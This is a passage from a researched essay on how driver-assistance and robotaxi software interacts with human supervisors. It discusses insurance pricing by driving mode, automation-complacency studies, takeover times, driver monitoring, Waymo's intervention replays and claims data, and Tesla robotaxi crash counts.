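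The flat price stops working once a competitor charges by mode. For 1,000 miles, a customer who engages the system 90% of the time would pay $33 under the two-price policy instead of $42 under the flat one, while a customer who engages it 10% of the time would pay $57. This gives heavy users a reason to leave the flat-price insurer and light users a reason to stay, though each light user costs that insurer $15 a month more than she pays. Cappelletti describes the same process, called anti-selection, for telematics in general. Insurers that do not offer telematics lose their lowest-risk customers, and their average cost per policy rises.

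Selection also makes Lemonade's results harder to interpret. Cappelletti expects careful drivers to sign up for telematics first, because they expect to save money. If Lemonade's customers turn out to have fewer claims than other Tesla owners, their own caution could be the reason. Comparing engaged and manual miles for the same customers would remove some of this bias, but not the bias from customers choosing when to engage the system.

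### Paying people to engage the system

A discount on engaged miles can lead people to use the software in different conditions, and so change the claims cost per mile on which the insurer based the discount. Suppose the customer with the $42 bill switches another 100 miles from manual to engaged, all in heavy rain or through roadworks. In those conditions, she and the software together cost the insurer 8 cents a mile, compared with 6 cents if she drove by hand. Her bill falls by $3 to $39, while her expected claims rise by $2 to $44. The average cost of an engaged mile rises from 3 cents to about 3.7, although neither the software nor her skill has changed.

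The insurer can lose money even when the software helps. In Tesla's 2025 data, driving with the software engaged had 9.5 fewer major collisions per 100 million miles than manual driving on highways, and 40.2 fewer on local access roads. A flat discount set at half the average manual rate would assume about 25 fewer on every type of road. If the software caused the differences, each highway mile that a customer switches to it would then lower her bill by more than it lowers expected claims. On local roads, the bill would fall by less than expected claims do.

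How strongly customers respond to these discounts is uncertain. At 3 cents a mile, engaging the system for a ten-mile drive in the snow saves 30 cents, which seems too little to persuade many people to do something that feels dangerous. But supporters of usage-based insurance count on customers changing their habits to save money, and Cappelletti lists this among its benefits. The same response could lead people to engage the system more often than they should. Tesla's discount stops growing once the owner engages the system for half of her miles, so above that point she saves nothing more by using it where its safety is doubtful. Lemonade, which advertises that "The more you drive with FSD, the less you pay", rewards every additional mile driven with the system engaged.

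Lemonade could weaken the incentive by varying the discount with road and weather as well as driving mode. Wininger told Reuters that the company sees every second of a customer's driving, so it may already have much of the data it would need. But this would make bills harder for customers to predict and rates harder for regulators to check.

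## How automation changes the person supervising it

A discount on engaged miles encourages owners to use the software more, and heavy use may change how well they supervise it. In the equation R = e × m + h, the miss rate m depends on the machine as well as the driver, so an analyst can't safely measure it once and reuse it. A driver who rarely has to correct her car gets little practice and has little reason to keep watching.

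In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automating the work of industrial operators and pilots. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People are bad at this kind of watching, and the automation takes away the practice they need to step in.

### What a rising miss rate does to the total

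Suppose a software update cuts dangerous machine errors from 100 to 10 per million miles, and the supervisor never causes harm herself, so h is zero. The effect on crashes depends on how her miss rate changes.

| | Machine errors per million miles (e) | Miss rate (m) | Crashes per million miles (e × m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| After, same miss rate | 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
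| After, miss rate of 5% | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| After, miss rate of 15% | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |

The update reduces crashes only if the miss rate rises less than tenfold. At 15%, better software has led to more crashes.

Human and machine risks therefore depend on each other, so they can't simply be added together. The harm from a driver's lapse depends on how often the software errs, and the software's reliability affects how often the driver lapses. A company that measured a 1% miss rate for drivers supervising an error-prone prototype and applied it to the improved software would forecast 0.1 crashes per million miles. The true rate could be five or fifteen times as high.

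The miss rate can also rise even if the supervisor has not changed. Suppose 90 of the original 100 errors are easy to catch and she misses 0.5% of them, while the other 10 are hard and she misses 5.5%. She has 0.45 + 0.55 = 1 crash per million miles, and her overall miss rate is 1%. If the update removes just the 90 easy errors, her miss rate rises to 5.5% although she is as attentive as before. This kind of rise cannot increase crashes, because the update only removes errors. If h stays at zero and the update adds no new kinds of error, crashes increase only if she gets worse at catching the errors that remain.

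### Watching for something that rarely happens

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to a task in which little happens. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that even motivated people cannot do this well for more than about half an hour.

Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, describe an earlier simulator experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, they did about as well with partial automation as when driving by hand, but with automation their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on. They became worse at telling hazards from harmless events and raised more false alarms. On the road, a false alarm could lead to needless braking or swerving, so a loss of vigilance might raise h as well as m, although the button presses don't show whether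 people would have avoided a collision.

Professional supervisors can lose focus too. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in the Phoenix area while its backup driver was watching television on her phone, according to the *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

Some inattention begins too soon for fatigue to explain it. *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways, found that immediately after drivers switched on Autopilot, glances down and to the center screen rose above 18% and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. These drivers seem to have decided that it was safe to look away.

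Long glances away from the road matter more than frequent ones, because a driver at 60 mph travels 176 feet during a two-second glance. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* used data from 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off. Off-road glances were longer with the system on, and 22% of glances down or to the center screen that were unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds. *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) found that 64% of glances were toward the road ahead with the system on, compared with 76% in manual driving. Drivers who have just taken over usually have a reason to look at the road, so data from around these moments may exaggerate the difference.

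### Four weeks with the same car

If attention declines because people get used to the machine, the decline should appear over weeks. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent ten people a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system, and filmed them driving (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). The longer the drivers used the system, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel.

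*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed that group and added two more. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or grooming. It covers only freeways and similar roads.

| Group | Weeks | Distracted, driving by hand | Distracted, Pilot Assist on | Hours with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
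| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were at first less distracted with the system on than with it off, but after two weeks they were more distracted with it on. The apparently large change in group B is based on 36 minutes of driving, about nine of which the drivers spent on other tasks. In group A, the difference between driving with the system on and off in the later weeks was not statistically significant.

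Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Volvo had updated the software by then, so it steered more continuously than in group A's cars. That fits the idea that better automation makes people worse supervisors, but group C also drove more, and its training had emphasized the system's benefits instead of its limits. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that driving a lot on roads where the system performs well may have made these drivers relax sooner. With nine people in the group, the study cannot separate these explanations.

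### Waiting for the car to act

A driver can watch the road and still miss an error because she expects the machine to handle it. In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse (relying too much on automation) from disuse (neglecting automation that would help). In a supervised car, misuse raises m.

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track in Sweden. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analyzed the video. The 76 participants supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat imitated a highly reliable automated system. The researchers had told participants to supervise at all times and warned them that the system could not handle some situations, such as objects in the lane.

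After half an hour, there was a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car in the lane. Drivers could first see it about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car in front then blocked their view until it swerved away, about three seconds before they would reach the object. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, some without ever touching the steering wheel.

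All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who said afterwards that they had trusted the car to handle the situation. None of the other 30 crashed. High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same point, roughly seven and a half seconds before the object. But the median high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 meters in those 0.8 seconds.

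People who have just hit something may explain it by saying they trusted the car, which weakens the trust ratings as evidence. High-trust drivers who avoided the object acted at nearly the same time as low-trust drivers, so trust cannot be the whole explanation. The 28% is a miss rate for one difficult error after a short drive on a track with no other traffic, so it shouldn't be applied to all the errors that software makes on the road.

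Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment that comes closer to testing whether a more capable machine makes its supervisor slower to react. It compared adaptive cruise control with ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for the car ahead. When the car ahead braked and the adaptive system failed without warning, drivers using it braked later than those using ordinary cruise control. They had learned to let the gap shrink a little while they waited for their own car to respond.

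Less trust in automation is not always safer. In *Do you trust me*, an experimenter in the back seat again imitated automation, but the car responded to the hazard with its own evasive maneuver. After a couple of hours of driving on public roads, most participants did not intervene. If the machine was acting correctly, interrupting it could have caused harm. A warning that makes drivers more suspicious could therefore lower m and raise h, and whether it prevents crashes depends on how often the machine is right.

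### Seeing a hazard without being ready for it

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris found that people who had left a task to automation were less aware of the situation and slower to resume the task when the automation failed.

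A 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues measured separately when drivers saw a hazard and when they acted on it. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town, sometimes by hand and sometimes with hands-free automation. The experimenters told them the automation would not respond to any hazards. Eye tracking showed no significant difference in how soon drivers looked at a pedestrian who stepped into the road or an oncoming car that turned across their path. With automation on, however, they began to brake or steer 0.6 to 1.0 seconds later than when driving by hand. At 30 mph, a car travels roughly 28 to 46 feet in that time.

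People driving manually often slowed before a pedestrian on the left had stepped out, but with automation on they typically reacted afterwards. Over-trust is a less convincing explanation here, since participants knew the car would not help them. Their hands and feet had farther to move, and they may have had less feel for what the car was about to do. The experimenters' instruction to keep the automation engaged as much as possible could also have contributed, since someone following it might hesitate to brake for a pedestrian who could still stop at the curb.

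Automation may improve awareness in some conditions, because a driver who no longer has to steer can spend more time looking around. Lennox and colleagues cite a study in which partial automation improved situation awareness among people experienced with it. They also describe Endsley's diary of driving a Tesla, which covers only one driver, though a well-informed one. With Autopilot on, she could look around more and notice more traffic, but over time her mind wandered and she started texting or adjusting the navigation.

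### Taking over quickly, and taking over well

A driver who recognizes an error still has to correct it in time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. People took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration, and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. More reliable software gives drivers less of this practice, so takeover times measured after several staged failures may underestimate how long a driver would take if the car hadn't failed in months.

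Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the meta-analysis used mean times, while collisions involve these slowest drivers. If drivers need two seconds on average and have three available, they all appear safe when judged by the average, but some may need more than three. The miss rate is the share of drivers who do.

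Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed 51 studies in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time* and estimated that takeover alerts cut takeover time by 64.7%. But the software cannot warn the driver about machine errors it has not detected, and these are often the most dangerous.

A driver can take over quickly and still crash, for example by swerving to avoid one car and hitting another. According to a summary by NRSO, a Greek road safety observatory, the same review found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering and less steady lane keeping. Urgency could cause both the speed and the roughness, so taking over faster may not itself make the driving rougher.

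Hands-free systems may add to the delay. *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* (Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, 2023) found that 14 drivers using GM's Super Cruise took over in 2.4 seconds when their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds when they had a hand on it. Regaining awareness took longer. Drivers looked back and forth between the road and the instruments, and their glances to the road began to recover only after 6.1 seconds. This delay is longer than Tesla's five-second window for counting a crash as automated.

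Skill loss happens more slowly, and there is less evidence of it in cars. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which people who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle drove less steadily than people who had been steering all along. But that loss of coordination was brief, so we can infer little from it about whether years of automation erode a driver's ability. Most owners still do much of their driving by hand, which should slow any decline.

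If manual skills fade, comparing engaged miles with manual miles becomes misleading. R_off rises, so the automation appears safer relative to manual driving even though it caused the decline in skill. A fleet comparison would include this harm.

### What driver monitoring can correct

Carmakers try to keep m low by monitoring the driver. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how 14 people new to partial automation responded to Autopilot's reminders over a month. The 2020 Model 3s in the study monitored drivers by checking for turning force on the steering wheel, not by using their cabin cameras. If a driver did not respond to a visual reminder, the car added sounds, and eventually it slowed down and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

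The drivers received 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, or about one every three miles. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of reminders that ended at the first, visual stage rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of those that escalated fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned to respond before the sounds began, but they also spent more time looking away and doing other things around the time of the reminders. The fall in escalated reminders therefore doesn't show by itself that supervision improved.

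The steering sensor was also an unreliable measure of whether the driver had a hand on the wheel. In 52% of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. Drivers could also stop a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee, which they did in about 3% of cases.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel may not help much. In the Swedish track experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Holding the wheel could matter more when the car steers wrongly. Pipkorn and colleagues cite another experiment in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road had to put their hands back on the wheel. More of them then intervened successfully when the car silently drifted out of its lane.

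Monitoring the driver's eyes tracks a more relevant behavior but doesn't correct misplaced expectations. In Victor and colleagues' study, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28% still crashed. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to share control.

Monitoring data might still help identify poor supervisors before they crash. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Slow responses to reminders also indicated a higher risk. An insurer could use such data to estimate how m differs between customers, but it would first need to know how many drivers with the same habits avoid crashing. Also, 21 crashes on a test track are too few to set a price.

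### Distracted drivers and falling crash rates

Several studies have found no added distraction. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found that Autopilot drivers kept their eyes on the road 89% of the time, which they consider consistent with manual driving. Where drivers looked was unrelated to whether they held the wheel. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018) followed 120 drivers for four weeks, far more than Reagan and colleagues did. Lennox and colleagues cite that study among those in which drivers did not rely too heavily on the systems or do more unrelated tasks while using them.

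These results are hard to reconcile with the less favorable ones, partly because the studies measured different things. Morando and colleagues' 64% is a share of glances, while the 89% is a share of time, and a single long look at the road counts as one glance. The studies also tested different systems. NHTSA's study used cars from 2018 or earlier, and drivers may have watched those systems closely because the software needed frequent correction. If so, both sets of results could be right, and attention would depend on how well the software works.

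Lennox and colleagues argue that attention is only a proxy for safety, and that every statistically significant result from crash studies indicates lower risk. They see no sign that changes in driver behavior have increased crashes overall. They also note that drivers may limit their distractions to easy stretches of road, where looking away does less harm.

The objection to proxies is sound, because a rise in distraction can overstate the rise in missed errors. Suppose a driver misses 1% of machine errors when attentive and 10% when distracted. If distraction rises from 15.2% to 31.8% of the time, as it did between manual driving and Pilot Assist for group C in the first two weeks, the miss rate rises from 2.4% to 3.9%. Distraction doubles, but misses rise by only about 60%, and by less if drivers choose safer moments to be distracted. Automation can also make errors easier to correct. Cicchino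 cites research in which adaptive cruise control increased the gaps between cars and reduced tailgating, which gives a supervisor more time to react.

The crash evidence is weaker than Lennox and colleagues suggest. Their significant result depends on Tesla's unexplained revision of its manual crash rate, and the fleet comparisons were too imprecise or confounded to rule out a modest increase in risk.

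Better crash data would still not settle whether automation makes people worse supervisors, because crash studies measure R rather than m, which is the subject of attention studies. In the earlier example, the miss rate rose from 1% to 5% while crashes halved, so a crash study showing a safer car and an attention study showing a less reliable driver would both be correct.

None of the road studies here measured the same drivers' miss rate with both less and more reliable software. The experiments make it likely that m rises as machines improve, at least for some drivers, but they don't show whether a tenfold improvement in software would raise it to 5% or 15%. Estimating the software's own error rate from a crash rate therefore requires a miss rate measured with that software, on drivers who have had time to get used to it.

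## Estimating the machine's risk without its supervisor

An analyst who has no reliable miss rate can try to estimate the machine's error rate from the supervisor's interventions. This is difficult because when a supervisor takes over in time, the data don't show what the machine would have done next or whether it would have crashed. Many interventions are unnecessary, and a few cause harm, as when a supervisor brakes for a shadow and the car behind hits hers.

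### How much the interventions can hide

Suppose that test drivers supervise a fleet for 10 million miles. They intervene 200 times, and there are 4 crashes, none of which they caused. Without them, those 4 crashes would still have happened, along with any that the interventions prevented. If the interventions prevented none, the machine's own rate is

4 / 10 = 0.4 crashes per million miles

If every intervention prevented a crash, the rate is

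(4 + 200) / 10 = 20.4 crashes per million miles

If people driving by hand on the same roads have 2 crashes per million miles, the machine alone could crash anywhere from one-fifth as often to ten times as often. Driving more miles would not narrow this range much, because the number of interventions grows with the miles driven.

To narrow it, someone has to judge each intervention. If simulation finds that 12 of the 200 averted a crash, the estimate becomes

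(4 + 12) / 10 = 1.6 crashes per million miles

The same count gives a miss rate, m, of 25%, because the test drivers failed to prevent 4 of the 16 crashes. The bounds alone allow anything from 2% to 100%. Even if the simulation is right every time, 16 crashes is a small sample, so the 95% interval for the machine's crash rate without its supervisor is wide, from about 0.9 to 2.6 per million miles.

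If a test driver's needless swerve had caused one of the 4 crashes, the lower bound would fall to 0.3.

### Replaying the seconds after a takeover

Waymo judges interventions by replaying them in simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Start the simulation at the moment of the takeover, with the car's actual position, speed and acceleration. Give the driving software the recorded sensor data and simulate where it would have steered the car over the next few seconds.
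2. Compare the simulated path with the recorded paths of everyone else on the road. If they never overlap, count no contact.
3. If they do overlap, replace the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car.
4. Check again for contact. If there is one, estimate its severity from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The third step is necessary because other people were reacting to what the test driver did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The test driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing down. If the car behind repeated its recorded movements, it would hit the test car, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

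The result therefore depends on assumptions about how quickly other people react and how hard they brake or swerve. Waymo based its models on real collisions and near-collisions, but for these results each model gave only one response to a given situation. Suppose ten interventions each left the driver behind with a 30% chance of braking too late. About three would have crashed, but a model driver with typical reactions stops in time all ten times, so the replay counts no crashes. A model that drew reaction times at random would come closer to three.

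Some assumptions are about how a particular person would behave. Late one night, a car came toward a Waymo in the Waymo's lane. In the replay, the Waymo brakes to a stop, but the other car still hits it at 29 mph because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If Waymo had assumed a more alert driver, the replay might have shown no contact.

Replay can miss crashes too. Road users whose paths don't overlap with the simulated car's keep their recorded movements, so the method would not find a crash between two other cars that swerved to avoid the simulated car. The models are also Waymo's own, so outsiders can't easily test them.

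### What Waymo's test drivers prevented

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with test drivers aboard in 2019, on roads around Phoenix with speed limits up to 45 mph. They also included 65,000 miles driven without anyone at the wheel. They counted every contact, including a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

The cars had 20 real contacts and 27 more that happened only in simulation. One of the real contacts occurred without a test driver, so the cars had 19 contacts with test drivers aboard, or about 3.1 per million miles. Without the drivers, they would have had 46, or about 7.5 per million miles. The table lists two of the real contacts as simulated because the replay was worse than what happened.

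| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

By these figures, the test drivers prevented at least 21 of the 25 angled and sideswipe contacts, but at most 2 of the rear-end ones. In nearly all the rear-end contacts, another driver ran into the back of the Waymo, which a test driver can do little to prevent. Including these contacts makes the test drivers look less effective than they were. They failed to prevent 41% of all contacts, but only 13% to 19% of those that were not rear-end.

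The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the replay. Schwall and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of disengagements, their term for any switch from automated to manual driving, led to no simulated contact. If that share applies to the 2019 data, 27 prevented contacts imply more than 27,000 disengagements. Most of these must have been routine, but if the replay missed a contact in even one in a thousand, the true number of prevented contacts would be about twice the estimate.

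One test of the method is whether driverless cars later had about as many contacts as it predicted. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 contacts in Waymo's first million miles without a test driver, compared with the 7.5 that the 2019 replays imply. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 95% interval around 20 runs from about 12 to 31. But Waymo was by then also operating in California, with different traffic and newer software, so the comparison neither confirms the replays nor shows that they were too optimistic. None of the 20 contacts led to a reported injury, and only two were serious enough to compare with those in a national database of crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow.

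### California's disengagement reports

Before driverless mileage was available, journalists and enthusiasts often ranked self-driving companies by test miles per disengagement, using reports that California required the companies to file. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) noted that Waymo had improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement to 11,000, but called the statistic messy. Companies reported different things, some disengagements mattered much more than others, and test drivers learned to take over whenever they felt at all uncomfortable.

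The count includes both interventions that averted a crash and those that did not, and the second group is usually much larger. The invented fleet above drives 50,000 miles per intervention. If the company persuaded its test drivers to skip half of the 188 unnecessary interventions, the figure would rise to about 94,000 miles with the same software. It would also rise if the drivers stopped paying attention and missed more real errors. A company that wanted a good ranking therefore had a reason to discourage caution, which could make testing more dangerous.

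The definition of a disengagement matters even more. Schwall and colleagues count every switch to manual driving, whereas California's rules covered only certain safety-related ones. They report more than 27,000 disengagements in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles, which is about fifty times the rate in Waymo's California filing. The two figures come from different places and years, but the difference in definitions probably explains most of a gap that large.

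### Insurance claims with and without a test driver

Waymo has records of its cars with a trained specialist driving by hand, with a specialist supervising the software, and with nobody at the wheel. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared insurance claims in all three conditions. The researchers work for Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers.

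They counted claims by other people for damage or injury, and only those that had led or would probably lead to a payment. This excludes many crashes for which Waymo had no responsibility, so the claims reflect errors by the software and the specialist better than a count of all contacts does. The figures below are claims per million miles, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

| Who was driving | Million miles | Property damage | Bodily injury |
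|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist by hand | 14.4 | 2.22 (1.52–3.13) | 0.55 (0.24–1.09) |
| Software, specialist supervising | 35.2 | 0.17 (0.06–0.37) | 0.09 (0.02–0.25) |
| Software alone | 3.9 | 0.78 (0.16–2.27) | 0 (0–0.95) |

For comparison, people living in the same areas had about 3.2 property damage claims and 1.1 injury claims per million miles. That baseline comes from more than 600,000 claims over an estimated 125 billion miles.

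The specialist and the software together had the lowest rate of property damage claims. The rate was about 4.5 times as high with the software alone and 13 times as high with the specialist driving by hand. In the notation used for partial automation, R is 0.17 and e is 0.78. If the specialists caused no harm of their own, m is 0.17 / 0.78, or 22%.

But the rate for the software alone is based on three claims and the supervised rate on six. The 95% interval for the ratio between them runs from about 0.7 to 21, so the specialists may have made no difference. The injury claims are even less informative. At the supervised rate, the software alone would be expected to have only a third of a claim over its 3.9 million miles, so a count of zero was likely even if the risk had not changed.

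Di Lillo and colleagues also pool the supervised and driverless miles and report 93% fewer property damage claims than the local baseline. A specialist was aboard for about 90% of the pooled miles, so the figure mostly measures the software and specialist together. The reduction for the software alone was 76%.

*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2025 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that extends the earlier insurance comparison with a baseline of local residents driving the latest vehicles. This baseline addresses the objection that new cars may have fewer claims than old ones regardless of who drives them. It improves the comparison with human drivers but does not help separate the software's contribution to risk from the specialist's.

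### Different roads, years and software

Even with many more claims, subtracting the supervised rate from the driverless rate would measure the specialists' contribution only if conditions were otherwise alike. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) warn in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* that crash rates from supervised testing do not necessarily reflect those of driverless cars. The most obvious reason is the missing supervisor, but the rates can also depend on where and when the cars drove and what software they ran.

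The mix of cities explains very little of the gap in the 2023 claims study. Di Lillo and colleagues calculated a separate human baseline for each condition, weighted by how its miles were split between Phoenix and San Francisco. The baselines for property damage were 3.17 for supervised driving and 3.26 for driverless, a difference of 3%. The baselines do not show which streets the cars used within each city, or at what time of day.

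Location could matter more as the service spreads. In the 2025 benchmarks by Scanlon and colleagues, the rate of freeway crashes with a reported injury was nearly 3.5 times as high in Atlanta as in Phoenix. If a company tested with specialists in Atlanta and ran driverless cars in Phoenix, its driverless cars would look safer for that reason alone.

The timing of the supervised and driverless miles also differs. The claims study covers January 2018 to August 2023. Waymo drove 6.1 million supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 alone, but only 65,000 driverless miles there between the start of 2019 and September 2020. Many of the supervised miles were therefore driven with early software, while nearly all the driverless miles probably used later versions.

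A company also removes its specialists only where it believes the software is ready. Both this selection and the newer software would lower the driverless claim rate and make the specialists look less useful than they were. Easy test miles could have the opposite effect. Waymo tested on freeways for years before it offered passengers freeway rides, and freeway miles tend to have fewer crashes. The study doesn't give enough detail to tell which bias is larger.

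The rules for assigning crashes were at least sensible. Di Lillo and colleagues assigned a collision to supervised driving if the software had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact, or if a specialist had taken over earlier but the software had put the car in the dangerous situation. The second rule covers failed handovers that the five-second window alone would miss.

A better comparison would use one software release on the same streets in the same weeks, with specialists in only some of the cars. Waymo could run this comparison safely only where it was already confident enough to remove the specialists.

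### 270 million miles without a driver

Driverless cars have now travelled far enough to give precise crash rates. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77 for the same areas, and 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 0.21. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), published in Fortune in November, gives these differences as reductions of 82% and 95%.

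The benchmark covers only surface streets, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and corrects for injury crashes that people never report to the police. An independent IIHS analysis of about 50 million miles supports the direction of the result. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% difference, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

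These results are strong evidence that replacing an average driver with Waymo's system reduces crashes on the streets where it operates. They do not show what a specialist would add, because measuring that would require an equally large supervised record from the same period. If a specialist could prevent half of the remaining injury crashes, the rate would fall from 0.67 to about 0.34. But 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, the type its test drivers rarely prevented in 2019.

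The average also covers many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles make firm conclusions difficult. A version with a new fault could run for some time before it noticeably changed an average over 271 million miles.

The conditions can change quickly, as they did on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways after three entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Sataua reported that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these errors would not appear in a crash rate.

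Waymo's specialists are now supervising the software on the roads where it recently failed. Even if the supervised cars have more crashes than the driverless ones over the next few months, that would therefore be weak evidence that the specialists are useless. Similarly, a hospital's intensive care unit has a higher death rate than its other wards because its patients are sicker.

### Tesla's robotaxis

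Tesla's robotaxis have also operated both with and without a safety monitor aboard, but their record supports much weaker conclusions. The service began in June 2025 with monitors in the cars. According to Motorhead, Tesla began removing them on January 22, 2026, and the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data up to that point, 19 with a monitor and 24 without.

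The driverless rate is therefore about 12 crashes per million miles. This figure includes contacts at walking speed, so it is not comparable with Waymo's rate of injury crashes or with police-reported crashes of human drivers. Waymo's first million driverless miles included 20 contacts, counting those that caused no damage.

To calculate the effect of removing the monitors, we need to know how many miles the robotaxis drove with them aboard. On December 2, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles in total. But Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total includes supervised rides, or testing before paid rides began. If the monitors were aboard for 1.6 million miles, the crash rate was the same with and without them. If they were aboard for 5 million, the rate roughly tripled after they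 left.

Tesla's claims about the driverless cars also need a definition of "notable". *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the company's claim on July 22. Motorhead counted three driverless crashes a month from May to July, so at least six happened before the announcement. Tesla may not have considered any of them notable.

The available figures suggest that robotaxi crashes have grown more slowly than mileage, contrary to Motorhead's claim. There were 18 driverless crashes by the end of August, and Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). In September there were 6 more crashes over nearly another million miles. If both mileage figures are right, the crash rate fell by about two-thirds. A change in routes could have contributed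 as much to the drop as better software.

The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi, has no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over the driving. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) reports eight crashes in the car's first two months of service. Its crash rate can't be compared with that of the Model Y robotaxis without the Cybercab's own mileage.

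### People who help from a distance

People remain part of the system even when no one supervises from inside the car. SAE's standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which someone elsewhere advises the software, from remote driving, in which that person steers, brakes and accelerates. A remote operator was driving in five Tesla robotaxi crashes.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, describes several crashes that happened while remote operators were driving. In Austin in July 2025, a safety monitor could not get the car to move, so a remote operator took over and drove it up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In Dallas in August 2026, a car had stopped between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and it touched the SUV at 0.4 mph when the remote operator moved it forward. In Austin the same month, a remote operator drove a car into a dumpster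 in an alley at about 1 mph.

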